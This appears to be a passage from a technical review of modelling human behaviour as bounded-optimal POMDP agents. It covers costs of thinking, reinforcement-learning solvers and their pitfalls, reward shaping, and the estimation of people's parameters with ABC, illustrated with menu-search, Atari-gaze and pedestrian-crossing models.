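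People can also save effort by reusing a plan. Kryven and colleagues had 30 people search mazes built from repeated parts and found that they tended to finish one part before starting the next, even when this was slower. One model planned an optimal search once for each kind of part and reused it, which made the search suboptimal over the whole maze. This model predicted people's routes better than models that planned for the whole maze with a limited horizon.

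### Charging for departures from habit

A modeller can also leave the steps of thinking out and charge for how much a policy adapts to circumstances. Economists who study rational inattention charge a person for the information they take in. Psychologists who study policy compression charge for how closely a person's actions depend on the situation. In *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), the agent has a default policy $\bar\pi$, such as a hospital's guidelines, and maximises

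$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t) - \kappa \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid b_t)}{\bar\pi(a_t)}\right)\right],$$

where $\kappa$ is the price of departing from the default. On average, the logarithm is zero if the agent always follows the default, and it grows as the agent's choices become more specific to its belief. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid b) = \frac{\bar\pi(a)\,e^{Q(b,a)/\kappa}}{\sum_{a'}\bar\pi(a')\,e^{Q(b,a')/\kappa}},$$

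where $Q(b,a)$ is the total the agent can expect after taking action $a$, including later charges.

Suppose the agent in the two-door game has a lead of two and must now open a door. By default it opens a door at random, and $\kappa$ is 5 points. Always opening the more likely door would earn 9.41 points on average but incur a charge of 3.47, leaving 5.94. The best policy opens the more likely door 85% of the time. It earns 8.12 on average and incurs a charge of 1.39, leaving 6.74 after rounding. The errors in this model are therefore deliberate, in the sense that avoiding them would not be worth the charge.

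When the default policy gives every action equal probability, this formula is the noise model with $\beta = 1/\kappa$, so the objection about the two stars also applies to it. The penalty depends on how unusual an action is, not on how hard it was to find.

Jarrett and colleagues add similar penalties for holding a distorted model of the world and for surprising changes of belief. They use these penalties to measure a doctor's flexibility, optimism and willingness to update beliefs. The measures are meant to describe behaviour, and the paper does not claim that the doctor's brain performs these calculations.

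### What a POMDP can absorb

Most of these proposals translate into a POMDP, but some change meaning on the way.

| Limit on thinking | As a POMDP | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Priced mental steps | Already one | Nothing |
| Metalevel MDP | One whose hidden facts stay fixed | Nothing |
| Planning depth | Each depth becomes an action with a price | The depth can vary from step to step |
| Inference budget | The progress of the search joins the state, and searching further becomes an action | The agent decides when to stop |
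| Charge for departing from a fixed default | The agent's action is to pick a set of probabilities | The set of actions becomes infinite |
| Charge for departing from its own average behaviour | No direct equivalent | The charge in one situation depends on behaviour in all the others |
| Best program for a given machine | Only in part | Limits on running time drop out |

Snider and colleagues modelled planning depth this way, using a POMDP in which the agent chooses how many rows to look ahead and loses $d$ points for looking $d$ rows ahead. In the solution, the agent looked two or three rows ahead at first and four rows ahead in the seventh and eighth steps. The researchers decided against fitting this model to people because it would need at least 19 free parameters, including a separate penalty for each depth and two parameters per depth for how scores turn into moves. But their illustration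 used a single rule for the penalty and the same two parameters at every depth, so a much smaller version is possible.

Treating an inference budget as a penalty on each step of thinking leads to the new prediction that people should think longer when more is at stake, whereas a fixed budget implies that they think equally long about trivial and important decisions. The larger budgets against stronger chess opponents fit the new prediction, but they are weak evidence because strong players tend to face strong opponents.

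### The regress and how to stop it

Even where the translation works, the model leaves out the effort of choosing the next mental step. In the two-door game, an agent should plan ahead if the effort of planning is worth less than 0.44 points, but it cannot know that figure without planning. If the modeller also counts the effort of working out the figure, the agent needs another calculation to decide whether working it out is worthwhile, and so on without end.

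The higher levels are also harder to solve. To find a good strategy for one condition of the gambling experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated 5 million decisions, although a person could open every cell of the table with 24 clicks. They acknowledge that making the best use of limited resources is itself an intractable problem. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding how to deliberate is often harder than the original decision.

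Russell and Subramanian's notion of a bounded optimal program avoids the regress of deliberating about how long to deliberate. The program includes all the agent's control of its own thinking, and the machine's speed and memory determine how long everything takes. Their example is a chess program with 8 megabytes of memory. There are $2^{2^{26}}$ programs of that size, most of which cannot play chess, but at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. A program that takes too long over its moves loses on time, so its expected results already account for the time it spends computing.

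They could identify the best program only for simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that must read an address before the next letter arrives. If the sorter can run several reading procedures and the deadline is known, the best program runs the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program runs the procedure with the highest accuracy after that deduction. The designer chooses the procedure in advance, so the machine does not deliberate about which one to use.

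The two-door game can show how limited memory changes which policy is best for an agent. Suppose the agent's memory holds only its latest glance. It cannot keep track of a lead, so it cannot follow the best policy overall. The best program it can run is to keep looking until two glances in a row agree. This scores 7.86 points on average, only 0.08 less than the best policy. After "left", "right", "right", for example, it opens the right-hand door with a lead of only one.

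A POMDP can represent this limit on memory, but it cannot easily represent a limit on how long the policy takes to run. That limit matters for a chess player or anyone else who has to think under time pressure.

Optimising over programs does not explain where a person's program comes from. Krueger and colleagues suggest that people have a limited set of heuristics acquired through evolution and learning. The effort of finding a good program then comes before the program is needed and is spread over later uses. If working out the best lead in the two-door game takes effort worth 44 points, the gains make up for it after 100 games. Someone who plays only once has no such reason to work it out, and a policy that the modeller computes without counting this effort is a poor guide to what that person will do.

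## Solving the model with reinforcement learning

The two-door game was small enough to solve by hand, but someone searching a menu or typing a message can be in billions of situations. Modellers therefore use an algorithm to find the policy, usually reinforcement learning (RL). RL does not guarantee the best policy, and the behaviour of a badly trained agent can look a lot like a human quirk.

### Why exact solutions do not scale

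As the first section explained, a POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP once beliefs replace hidden states. But the probabilities in a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so a modeller cannot list the value of each belief.

Kaelbling and colleagues get round this by comparing plans. A plan specifies the first action and what to do after each possible observation, up to a fixed number of actions. Its expected value is an average of its values in the hidden states, so it forms a straight line when plotted against the belief. The best achievable value at any belief is the highest of these lines. The algorithm therefore keeps only the plans that are best for at least one belief, and uses them to build plans that are one action longer. For the two-door game, the first four rounds look like this:

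| Actions allowed | Candidate plans | Plans worth keeping | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 75 | 9 | 7.8 |

With more rounds, the value approaches 7.94, which is what an agent with unlimited glances can earn.

The algorithm builds longer plans by combining each action with every way of assigning a kept plan to each observation. The credit card fraud model has 11 actions and up to 19,683 observations, so even two kept plans could give $11 \times 2^{19683}$ candidates. Kaelbling and colleagues' own algorithm avoids listing them all by searching for beliefs at which the current plans are not the best available, but it can still take exponentially long on some problems.

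No algorithm is likely to remove this difficulty. Computers can solve ordinary MDPs in polynomial time, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy for a POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem.

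*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always tell whether some policy earns more than a given total. If later rewards count for less, an algorithm can get as close to the best value as the modeller likes, because rewards in the distant future hardly matter. But it may take far too long. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that fast algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy whose value is within a fixed amount or proportion of the best.

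These results describe the hardest POMDPs. The two-door game is easy to solve even though it also has no limit on its steps. A psychological model may be easy too, but the modeller cannot rely on a general guarantee, so they have to test the solver on that model.

### Choosing an approximate method

The simplest approach is to replace the belief with a short summary of past observations and keep a table of estimates. This is how the menu and fraud models used Q-learning. After taking action $a$ in situation $x$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $x'$, the algorithm makes the update

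$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a')\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose that the agent in the two-door game is at a lead of one, currently values another glance at 8.0 points and has a learning rate of 0.1. If the glance agrees with the earlier ones, the term in brackets is −0.5 + 9.41, or 8.91, and the estimate rises to 8.09. If the glance disagrees, the term is 7.44 and the estimate falls to 7.94. Over many games, the estimate settles around the correct value, 8.44.

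Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning reaches the correct values from any starting estimates if the learning rate shrinks suitably. It also has to keep trying every action in every situation. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent's summary of its history leaves out something that affects the future.

A table of values becomes impractical when there are too many situations to visit. A neural network can then estimate the values and generalise between similar situations. Its input can be raw pixels, the last few observations or the contents of a simulated memory. Chandramouli and colleagues note that methods which learn values, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), tend to suit tasks with a list of separate actions. Methods that adjust the policy directly can also handle continuous actions, such as pointing anywhere on a screen. Their typing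 model uses one of these, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). However, training deep networks is often unstable.

Chandramouli and colleagues describe PPO as an off-policy method, but it is on-policy. An off-policy method can learn from actions chosen by another policy. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next. PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy, learns from it for a few rounds and then discards it. A modeller who uses PPO therefore needs a simulation fast enough to keep producing new experience, and cannot simply train PPO on old recordings.

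The third approach is to plan by simulation at the moment of each decision. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced an algorithm of this kind called POMCP. It represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. To choose an action, it repeatedly picks a particle, plays the simulation forward from that state and records the total reward. The results go into a tree that branches with each action and observation. Within the tree, the algorithm picks the action with the highest value of

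$$V(ha) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}},$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $ha$ is that history followed by action $a$, $V$ is the average reward from there and $N$ counts visits. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how strongly.

After the agent acts, POMCP simulates that action from its particles and keeps the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one. Silver and Veness prove that its value estimates converge to the optimal values if the belief is correct and the number of steps is finite. POMCP needs only a simulator, and a modeller who has specified a POMDP already has one.

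Silver and Veness tested POMCP on Battleship, which has about $10^{18}$ states, and on a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states, in which the player senses only its surroundings. POMCP finished Battleship more than 50 moves sooner than random play, and more than 25 moves sooner than the common human strategy of firing at random while avoiding squares that earlier hits have ruled out. The search tree helped only slightly in Battleship, since random simulations without it did almost as well. In Pac-Man, the tree doubled the score from 130 to 260 when the algorithm had no hints about good moves.

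| Method | What it needs | Models it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Few states and observations, with known probabilities | Small problems such as the two doors, for testing other methods |
| Tabular Q-learning | A short summary with few possible values | Menu search, the fraud task |
| Deep network | A fast simulation and a lot of training | Typing from pixels, video games, continuous movements |
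| POMCP | A simulator and time to plan before each action | Large hidden worlds in which a person meets each situation only once |

POMCP can take longer to produce behaviour than a trained network, because it plans again at every step. This matters when the modeller has to simulate thousands of trials for each participant.

### Solver, theory of learning or engineering

A reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as a mathematical tool, a psychological theory or a piece of engineering, and the models described so far use it as a mathematical tool. Howes and colleagues write of the fraud model that "the Q-learning process is not a theoretical commitment". Its only purpose is to find the best policy, and they accept any algorithm that converges on the same one. The menu model trained on 20 million menus, which would take a person who opened 100 menus a day almost 550 years. Its learning curve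 therefore does not predict how a beginner improves.

Psychologists also use RL as a theory of learning. In that role, the learning rate describes a person, and the modeller estimates it from the sequence of that person's choices. For the fraud task, a theory of learning would have to explain how participants' choices changed as they found out which cues to trust, whereas the fraud model describes only the choices they should end up making.

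Engineers use RL to build agents that perform well, and they judge an algorithm by its score. Modellers also want a high score, because their theory assumes that people behave as well as their limits allow. If a new algorithm finds a better policy for the same POMDP, the modeller has to accept its predictions, even if the old policy looked more human. The old policy's resemblance to people came from the solver's failure to find the better policy, not from the limits in the theory.

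### Helping the solver without changing the person

RL works poorly when rewards are rare. An agent that presses keys at random on a 27-key keyboard types a given five-letter word correctly about once in 14 million attempts, so an agent rewarded only for correct words would learn almost nothing. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but careless shaping can make an agent keep returning to the same rewarding place instead of finishing the task.

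A safe form of shaping uses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state a number. The agent then receives an extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Grześ credits this formula to Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that nearly all the extra rewards cancel. The agent gains each state's potential when it enters the state and loses it on leaving. For an episode that ends after $N$ steps, the total with shaping is

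$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $U$ is the original total. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. The final potential is not, because the agent's choices affect where the episode ends. The modeller therefore has to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when a time limit cuts it off. The discount factor in the formula must also be the same as the one in the task.

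Grześ gives an example of how shaping can change which policy is optimal when terminal states have nonzero potentials. An agent can end an episode in one state for a reward of 0 or in another for a reward of 100, and the potentials of these states are 1,000 and 10. With shaping, the first ending is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.1.

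In a psychological model, the error can be harder to notice. Suppose a modeller speeds up learning in the two-door game by rewarding the agent for becoming more confident, with a potential of 10 times the probability of the likelier door. If the potential keeps its value when the agent opens a door, the agent in effect collects the prize twice. With an accuracy of 0.65, the best lead at which to open a door then rises from one to two. An observer would conclude that the simulated person was careful, although the extra caution came from the reward added to speed up learning.

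Chandramouli and colleagues recommend potentials, but their example has the wrong sign. They suggest using the distance to the goal as the potential so that the agent gains by getting closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving from a distance of 3 to a distance of 2 would add 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 to the reward, while moving away to a distance of 4 would add 0.6. The potential should be minus the distance, which reverses both signs. The mistake leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the final potential is zero, but it steers the agent away from the goal during training, so learning may be slow or fail.

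Their typing model uses a different kind of shaping, which does change the goal. A reward for perfectly typed text proved too rare, so they replaced it with one based on the proportion of wrong characters. In a 20-character message with one typo, an error exponent of 1 and a time penalty of 0.03 per second, correcting the typo adds 0.05 to the reward, which justifies spending at most 1.7 seconds on it. The original all-or-nothing reward would justify up to 33 seconds. The new reward may describe people better, but it is a claim about what typists want, and the modeller has to defend it.

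Curriculum learning can also help by starting the agent on an easy version of the task and moving it to harder ones as it improves. Chandramouli and colleagues suggest that a typing agent could begin with single characters, then learn words and finally phrases. They note that there is little theory on designing the stages. In these models, the training tasks also represent the person's experience, so the final stage has to match that experience and last long enough for the agent to adapt. If a curriculum began with short menus and training stopped too early, the policy would represent someone who had rarely seen a long menu.

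### When the solver's faults look human

Some faults are easy to miss because they resemble ordinary human weaknesses. Q-learning agents usually explore by taking a random action from time to time. If the modeller forgets to turn this off after training, and the agent in the two-door game picks one of its three actions at random one time in ten, it is correct only about 84% of the time instead of 94%, and the extra errors would look like lapses of attention.

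POMCP can produce an agent that seems stubborn. After two "left" glances, the belief in the left door is 0.941. If the algorithm represents this belief with only 20 particles, there is about a 30% chance that all 20 will have the prize on the left. An agent that kept looking would then remain certain of the left door whatever it saw. Silver and Veness recommend adding altered particles to prevent this.

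Differences caused by random seeds can look like differences between people. A seed sets the random numbers used in training, so two runs of the same model with different seeds may end with different policies. Suppose that one run in the two-door game learns to wait for a lead of one and another learns to wait for a lead of two. They would look like a hasty person and a careful one, although both have the same eyesight and the same goals. The hasty agent is undertrained, because it scores 7.5 and the careful one scores 7.94. But a modeller who tested each policy on only 100 games could easily miss this, because the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.47.

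An agent can also overfit to its training tasks. If the menu model had practised on only a few menus, it could have memorised where their commands were, and its quick searches would have looked like general search skill. Training and testing on newly generated menus prevented this. Chandramouli and colleagues varied both the keyboard and the simulated person's abilities when training the typing model, which also helps with fitting, as the next section explains.

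Several checks can expose such faults:

- **Plateau.** The modeller trains until the score stops improving, as Howes and colleagues describe for the menu and fraud models. This is necessary but not sufficient. In the exact solution of the two-door game, the value at the start stays at 7.5 between two and three actions and then rises again. The value at a belief of 0.8 rises from 8 to 8.3 over the same round, so checking every belief would have revealed that the solution was unfinished.
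- **Several seeds.** The modeller trains the same model several times and compares both scores and behaviour. If the scores differ, some runs failed, and the modeller should keep the policy that earns the most, even if another fits people better. If the scores are equal but the behaviour differs, the model allows several equally good strategies, and people may differ in the same way.
- **A second algorithm.** Agreement between two different methods is reassuring, but only if both can find the best policy. Howes and colleagues list QMDP as an alternative to Q-learning. QMDP values each action as if the hidden state will become visible immediately afterwards. In the two-door game, it therefore values any glance at 9.5 points and opens a door only when its belief exceeds 0.95. It waits for a lead of three and averages 7.42 points, so its agent would seem overcautious.
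- **A small version with a known answer.** The modeller runs the same code on a problem such as the two doors, where the agent should average 7.94 points and 2.94 glances. This can reveal coding errors and badly chosen settings, although success on a small problem does not guarantee success on a large one.

The modeller can also write a simple policy by hand. If it earns more than the trained policy, the training has failed. The fraud model would be worth testing this way, since it looks at about six cues when looking at one appears to be better.

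### CR-Eyes: learning where to look from pixels

*CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to three Atari games, *Asterix*, *Seaquest* and *H.E.R.O.* The agent jointly learns where to look and how to play. At each step, it moves its gaze to one of 25 positions on the screen and presses a button or pauses the game. It sees only the patch it is looking at, and its memory holds the last four patches. The reward is the game score minus penalties for pausing and for large eye movements. The policy is a DQN with one output for gaze and another for play, trained for 3 million steps.

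Lorenz and colleagues chose this design partly because of findings about how people learn to coordinate their senses and movements, so the algorithm is not quite a neutral solver. However, they compare only the trained agent with people and make no claims about how it learned.

They compared its scores with those of non-expert people, of a standard DQN that sees the whole screen, and of players in another study who could pause the game:

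| Game | CR-Eyes, no pausing | CR-Eyes, pausing | Non-experts | Standard DQN | Players who could pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 495 | 619 | 620 | 6,012 | 135,000 |
| *Seaquest* | 20 | 68 | 156 | 5,286 | 64,710 |
| *H.E.R.O.* | 5,112 | 8,649 | 6,087 | 19,950 | 77,185 |

Without pausing, the agent scored about as well as non-experts in *Asterix* and *H.E.R.O.* but far worse in *Seaquest*. Pausing helped people much more than it helped the agent. In *H.E.R.O.*, the agent learned never to pause, yet its score was 69% higher when pausing was allowed. Something else must have raised the score, such as chance variation between training runs or another difference between the two settings.

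Because the agent's games unfolded differently from people's, Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate network on human eye movements to predict where people would have looked in the agent's games. The agent's gaze resembled people's in overall distribution, at least early in a game, but it looked at things in a different order. In one scene from *Asterix*, the player's character was in the top left corner while the agent kept looking at an empty area on the right. People looked ahead to where something was about to happen, whereas the agent regularly missed approaching enemies.

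People and the agent both paused rarely, but this similarity is weak evidence because Lorenz and colleagues had tuned the penalties to match human data. People preferred short pauses and mostly paused in complicated situations, whereas the agent's pauses were spread evenly across lengths and tended to come just before it lost.

Lorenz and colleagues suspect that the solver causes much of the misfit. A DQN learns which actions lead to reward without learning how the game works, so it may be poor at combining several glances into a prediction. The *Asterix* scores support this explanation. Players who could pause scored about 22 times as high as a standard DQN that saw the whole screen, so limited eyesight cannot explain the whole gap. But the agent also lacks peripheral vision, which people use to notice enemies. Lorenz and colleagues propose adding it, and replacing the DQN with Dreamer,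 an algorithm that learns a model of the game and scored higher than the pausing players in two of the three games. Making these changes one at a time would show how much of the misfit comes from the solver and how much from the simulated eye.

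## Estimating a person's limits and preferences from behaviour

A policy is trained for one simulated person, whose eyesight, memory and goals the modeller fixes beforehand. To describe a real person, the modeller has to work backwards and look for the limits and goals whose best policy behaves as that person does. This is slow because each guess changes the problem and so needs a newly trained policy. For example, a simulated person with sharper eyesight may do better to skip items in a menu, so the modeller cannot simply reuse a policy trained for weaker eyesight.

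Training one policy for a simplified version of the menu model took about two hours in *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues, 2019), so a single processor could test about ten parameter settings a day. Economists who estimate preferences from choices face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that solve the whole decision problem again at every step of the parameter search.

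The likelihood, which is the probability that a model with given parameters would produce the observed data, usually has no formula either. The two-door game is an exception. If an agent looks once with accuracy 0.8, the binomial distribution gives the probability that it opens the wrong door in 20 games out of 100. For a menu search that lasted 920 milliseconds, the modeller would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of fixations and observations that could have taken that long. That sum has too many terms to compute, although simulating a single search is easy.

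### Searching with few simulations

Many modellers have taken parameter values from earlier studies instead of estimating them, as Chen and colleagues did for menus. The simplest automatic method of estimation is grid search, which tries evenly spaced values of each parameter. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues tried 512 combinations of three parameters, which took 660 hours of processor time. A grid with the same spacing for five parameters would need 32,768 policies, one for each combination, and take almost five years on one processor.

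A local search such as the Nelder–Mead method starts from one guess and repeatedly adjusts it to improve the match. It needs fewer policies, but it doesn't account for chance variation in the simulated results. When Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used it on the menu model, the model's predictions for people outside the fitted group improved at first and then got worse, because the search had begun to favour guesses that matched well only by chance.

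Bayesian optimisation allows for this variation. It fits a smooth statistical surface to the results so far and tracks how uncertain the surface is in each region. It then chooses new values to try, some where the surface predicts a good match and some where little is known.

Unlike these methods, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) shows which parameter values remain plausible, and it needs no likelihood formula. Suppose that in the two-door game a glance subtracts 1 point and someone opens the wrong door in 20 of 100 games. The modeller repeatedly draws a glance accuracy at random between 0.5 and 1, computes the best strategy for it, simulates 100 games, and keeps the accuracy if the simulated agent makes between 18 and 22 errors. The modeller keeps about one draw in ten, and 95% of the kept values lie between roughly 0.70 and 0.87.

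In general, ABC approximates the probability of the parameters $\theta$ given the data $D$ by

$$\tilde p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\,\Pr(d_\theta < \varepsilon),$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the prior distribution, which records how plausible each value was beforehand, $d_\theta$ is the discrepancy between real and simulated data, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest discrepancy the modeller accepts. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a better approximation and discards more simulations.

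Rejecting nine in ten simulations is harmless in the door example but takes too much computation for menus, so Kangasrääsiö and colleagues combined ABC with Bayesian optimisation. Their method fits a surface that predicts, for each $\theta$, a discrepancy with mean $\mu(\theta)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(\theta)$. The probability that the discrepancy falls within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is then about $\Phi\big((\varepsilon-\mu(\theta))/\sigma(\theta)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The modeller can calculate this probability even for values of $\theta$ that have not been simulated.

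### Fitting the menu model

Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues had first applied this method to the menu model three years earlier, in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016). They used the same recordings of eight-item menu searches as Chen and colleagues, but gave the fitting procedure only the search times. At first they estimated one parameter, the duration of a fixation, with a prior centred on 300 milliseconds. Training 100 policies on 40 processors took 20 hours.

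The estimate was 244 milliseconds, well below the 400 that Chen and colleagues had set by hand. The average predicted search time fell from 1.49 seconds to 0.93, and the people had averaged 0.92. This agreement hid a large failure. People finished much sooner when the target was missing from the menu than when it was there, and the model did the opposite. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues then required the model to match both cases at once, and added one assumption at a time:

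| Version | Estimated fixation (ms) | Search time, target missing / present (ms) | Fixations, target missing / present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 210 | 1,500 / 770 | 6.0 / 3.1 |
| Plus a delay for selecting an item | 170 | 1,300 / 1,000 | About the same |
| Plus a chance of recalling the whole menu at the first glance | 290 | 570 / 980 | 1.8 / 2.1 |
| Plus a chance of reading the neighbouring items | 280 | 640 / 1,000 | 2.0 / 2.2 |
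| People | | 490 / 970 | 1.9 / 2.2 |

Recall makes the biggest difference, and it is plausible because participants saw the same menus repeatedly. Its estimated probability is less certain, because it fell from 87% in the third version of the model to 69% in the fourth, where the simulated person could also read neighbouring items 93% of the time. Both abilities explain why people looked at only about two items, so the estimate for one depends on whether the model includes the other.

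The solver was another source of uncertainty. None of three new training runs of the original model reproduced the peak of gazes at the fifth item that Chen and colleagues had reported. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues suspect that several search strategies are almost equally good and that different runs settle on different ones. They also write that the original agent was trained on a fixed set of 10,000 menus, which conflicts with Chen and colleagues' description of a new menu for every trial.

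They then fitted the model to five people separately, estimating only recall and the reading of neighbouring items. Recall ranged from 54% to 76% and reading from 87% to 96%. For most of the five, the individual model beat the group model on at least three of four measures. They appear to have tested each individual model on the same data they fitted it to, which favours the individual models, although the fit did not use the two measures that counted fixations. The individual model still failed for the most unusual person, who looked at more items when the target was absent than when it was present.

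In the 2019 comparison, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues gave four methods about 700 hours of processor time each, on the same three parameters:

| Method | Fixation (ms) | Selection delay (ms) | Probability of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 260 | 150 | 0.61 |
| Nelder–Mead | 220 | 290 | 0.51 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 150 | 430 | 0.22 |
| ABC | 220 | 290 | 0.58 |

They acknowledge that none of the methods had properly converged. But part of the disagreement comes from the model, which predicts nearly the same search times for short fixations with slow selection and poor recall as for longer fixations with quick selection and good recall. Other research puts average fixations between 225 and 400 milliseconds, so the result of Bayesian optimisation is implausible. ABC avoided it because its prior included that knowledge. This is a sensible use of a prior, but it means that the search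 times alone did not determine the parameter values.

### What the two doors can reveal about a player

More computing power would not remove this kind of ambiguity. Suppose a researcher watches someone play the two-door game for a prize of 10 points. The player always glances once and opens the door they saw. The researcher wants to know how accurate the player's glances are and how much time and effort a glance takes, measured in points.

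A player who looks once is wrong exactly as often as their glance is, so we can estimate the glance's accuracy from the player's error rate. An accuracy of 0.8 produces errors in 20% of games, and an accuracy of 0.65 produces errors in 35%. A result of 20 errors in 100 games is about 226 times as probable under the higher accuracy.

Behaviour does not reveal the exact penalty a player attaches to a glance. With an accuracy of 0.8, glancing once is the best strategy for any penalty between 0.73 and 3 points. With an accuracy of 0.65, it is best between 0.47 and 1.5 points. Two players with an accuracy of 0.8 and penalties of 1 and 2 points therefore behave identically, and more games would not distinguish them.

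Changing the prize does separate them, because the best strategy depends on the ratio of the price to the prize. At an accuracy of 0.8, the player should wait for a lead of two once the prize exceeds 13.75 times the price. If the player glances once for a prize of 13 points but waits for a lead of two at 14, the price is between 0.95 and 1.02 points. This assumes that 14 points are worth 1.4 times as much to the player as 10.

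Real players are less consistent, and their lapses are informative too. Suppose that players choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, the noise model from an earlier section, and that a player with an accuracy of 0.8 takes a further glance about 25% of the time when one door is ahead by one. A price of 1 with $\beta = 3$ and a price of 1.5 with $\beta = 1.06$ both predict this. They give different predictions for the start of the game, where the first player would open a door without looking in about 0.5% of games and the second in 29%. Fitting the model to every decision can distinguish the two, while fitting it to a summary such as the average number of glances may not.

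Parameter recovery can reveal such problems before the modeller collects any data. The modeller simulates the planned experiment with chosen parameter values and the planned number of trials, fits the simulated data as if they came from a person, and compares the estimates with the chosen values. Repeating this across the plausible range shows which parameters can be estimated accurately and which ones trade off against each other. For the doors with a fixed prize, the modeller would recover the accuracy but not the price. With ABC, the estimate of the price would mostly reflect the prior within the range that the behaviour allows.

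Because the model generated the data, successful recovery shows that the experiment could reveal the parameters if the model were true, but not that the model is true of people.

### One policy for many simulated people

A modeller can avoid training a separate policy for every guess at a person's parameters by making the parameters an input to the policy. At the start of each practice attempt, the simulator draws new parameter values, such as the amount of noise in the agent's vision, and the network receives them along with the agent's observations. After one long training run, the modeller can obtain the behaviour of any simulated person in the training range by changing that input. This does not change the psychological theory, which need not assume that people know how noisy their own vision is.

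Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, used such a policy to model 20 people who stood at a virtual zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Each person saw 14 approaching cars, for 280 trials in total. The cars travelled at about 7 or 14 metres per second and started 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 seconds away. Six of the 14 kept their speed and eight braked to a stop.

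The hidden state includes the car's position and speed. Every tenth of a second, the agent either goes or waits. It sees how far below the horizon the car appears, with a random error in the angle, so it judges distant cars less precisely. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, turns these glimpses into a belief about the car's position and speed. A collision subtracts 20 points, and a safe crossing earns

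$$r = 20 - 0.01\,t - \frac{\ell}{\hat\tau},$$

where $t$ is the time taken, $\hat\tau$ is the agent's estimate of the time until the car arrives, and $\ell$ is the strength of its dislike of cars that loom up quickly. Wang and colleagues keep the result between −20 and 20. The two parameters they estimate are $\ell$ and the size of the angular error.

An agent with perfect vision and no dislike of looming crossed at once whenever it had time. An agent with both noisy vision and a dislike of looming reproduced four effects known from research on pedestrians. People cross more readily when a car would take longer to reach them and, for the same arrival time, when it is travelling faster. When a car is braking close by, they cross sooner if it started out slower, and also if it stops further away. Agents with only one of the two features missed at least one effect. The earlier model in *Modeling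 human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (2023) had only noisy vision and reproduced two of the four effects.

In the model, the effect of speed is part of the best policy for someone with noisy vision, whereas earlier researchers had treated it as a bias in how people judge time. Wang and colleagues suspect that noisy vision gives more scattered estimates of arrival time for slow cars, which makes caution worthwhile. But in their human data, the effect of speed on the proportion of people who crossed fell just short of statistical significance.

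To fit each person, they ran the trained policy for a grid of parameter values and smoothed the simulated crossing times into probability curves. They then multiplied the heights of the curves at the times the person pressed the button to get the likelihood. They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood, with lower values indicating a better model.

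| Model | Fitted parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 | −1,289 | 2,578 |
| Dislike of looming only, fitted per person | 20 | −594 | 1,227 |
| Noisy vision only, fitted per person | 20 | −588 | 1,215 |
| Both, fitted per person | 40 | −533 | 1,146 |
| Both, one pair of values for everyone | 2 | −547 | 1,098 |

In the last row, giving each person their own values adds 38 parameters and improves the log-likelihood by only 14, so the data do not support separate estimates. Either fourteen trials per person are too few, or these people differed little in the two respects that the model measures. Wang and colleagues present fitting individuals as a strength of the method, and with more data it may be.

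A conditioned policy may be slightly wrong for each simulated person because one network has to serve them all. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each pair of parameter values and found that these policies matched people less well than the shared one. The two methods would have made the same predictions if both had found the best policies, so either at least one had not, or chance differences between training runs affected the comparison.

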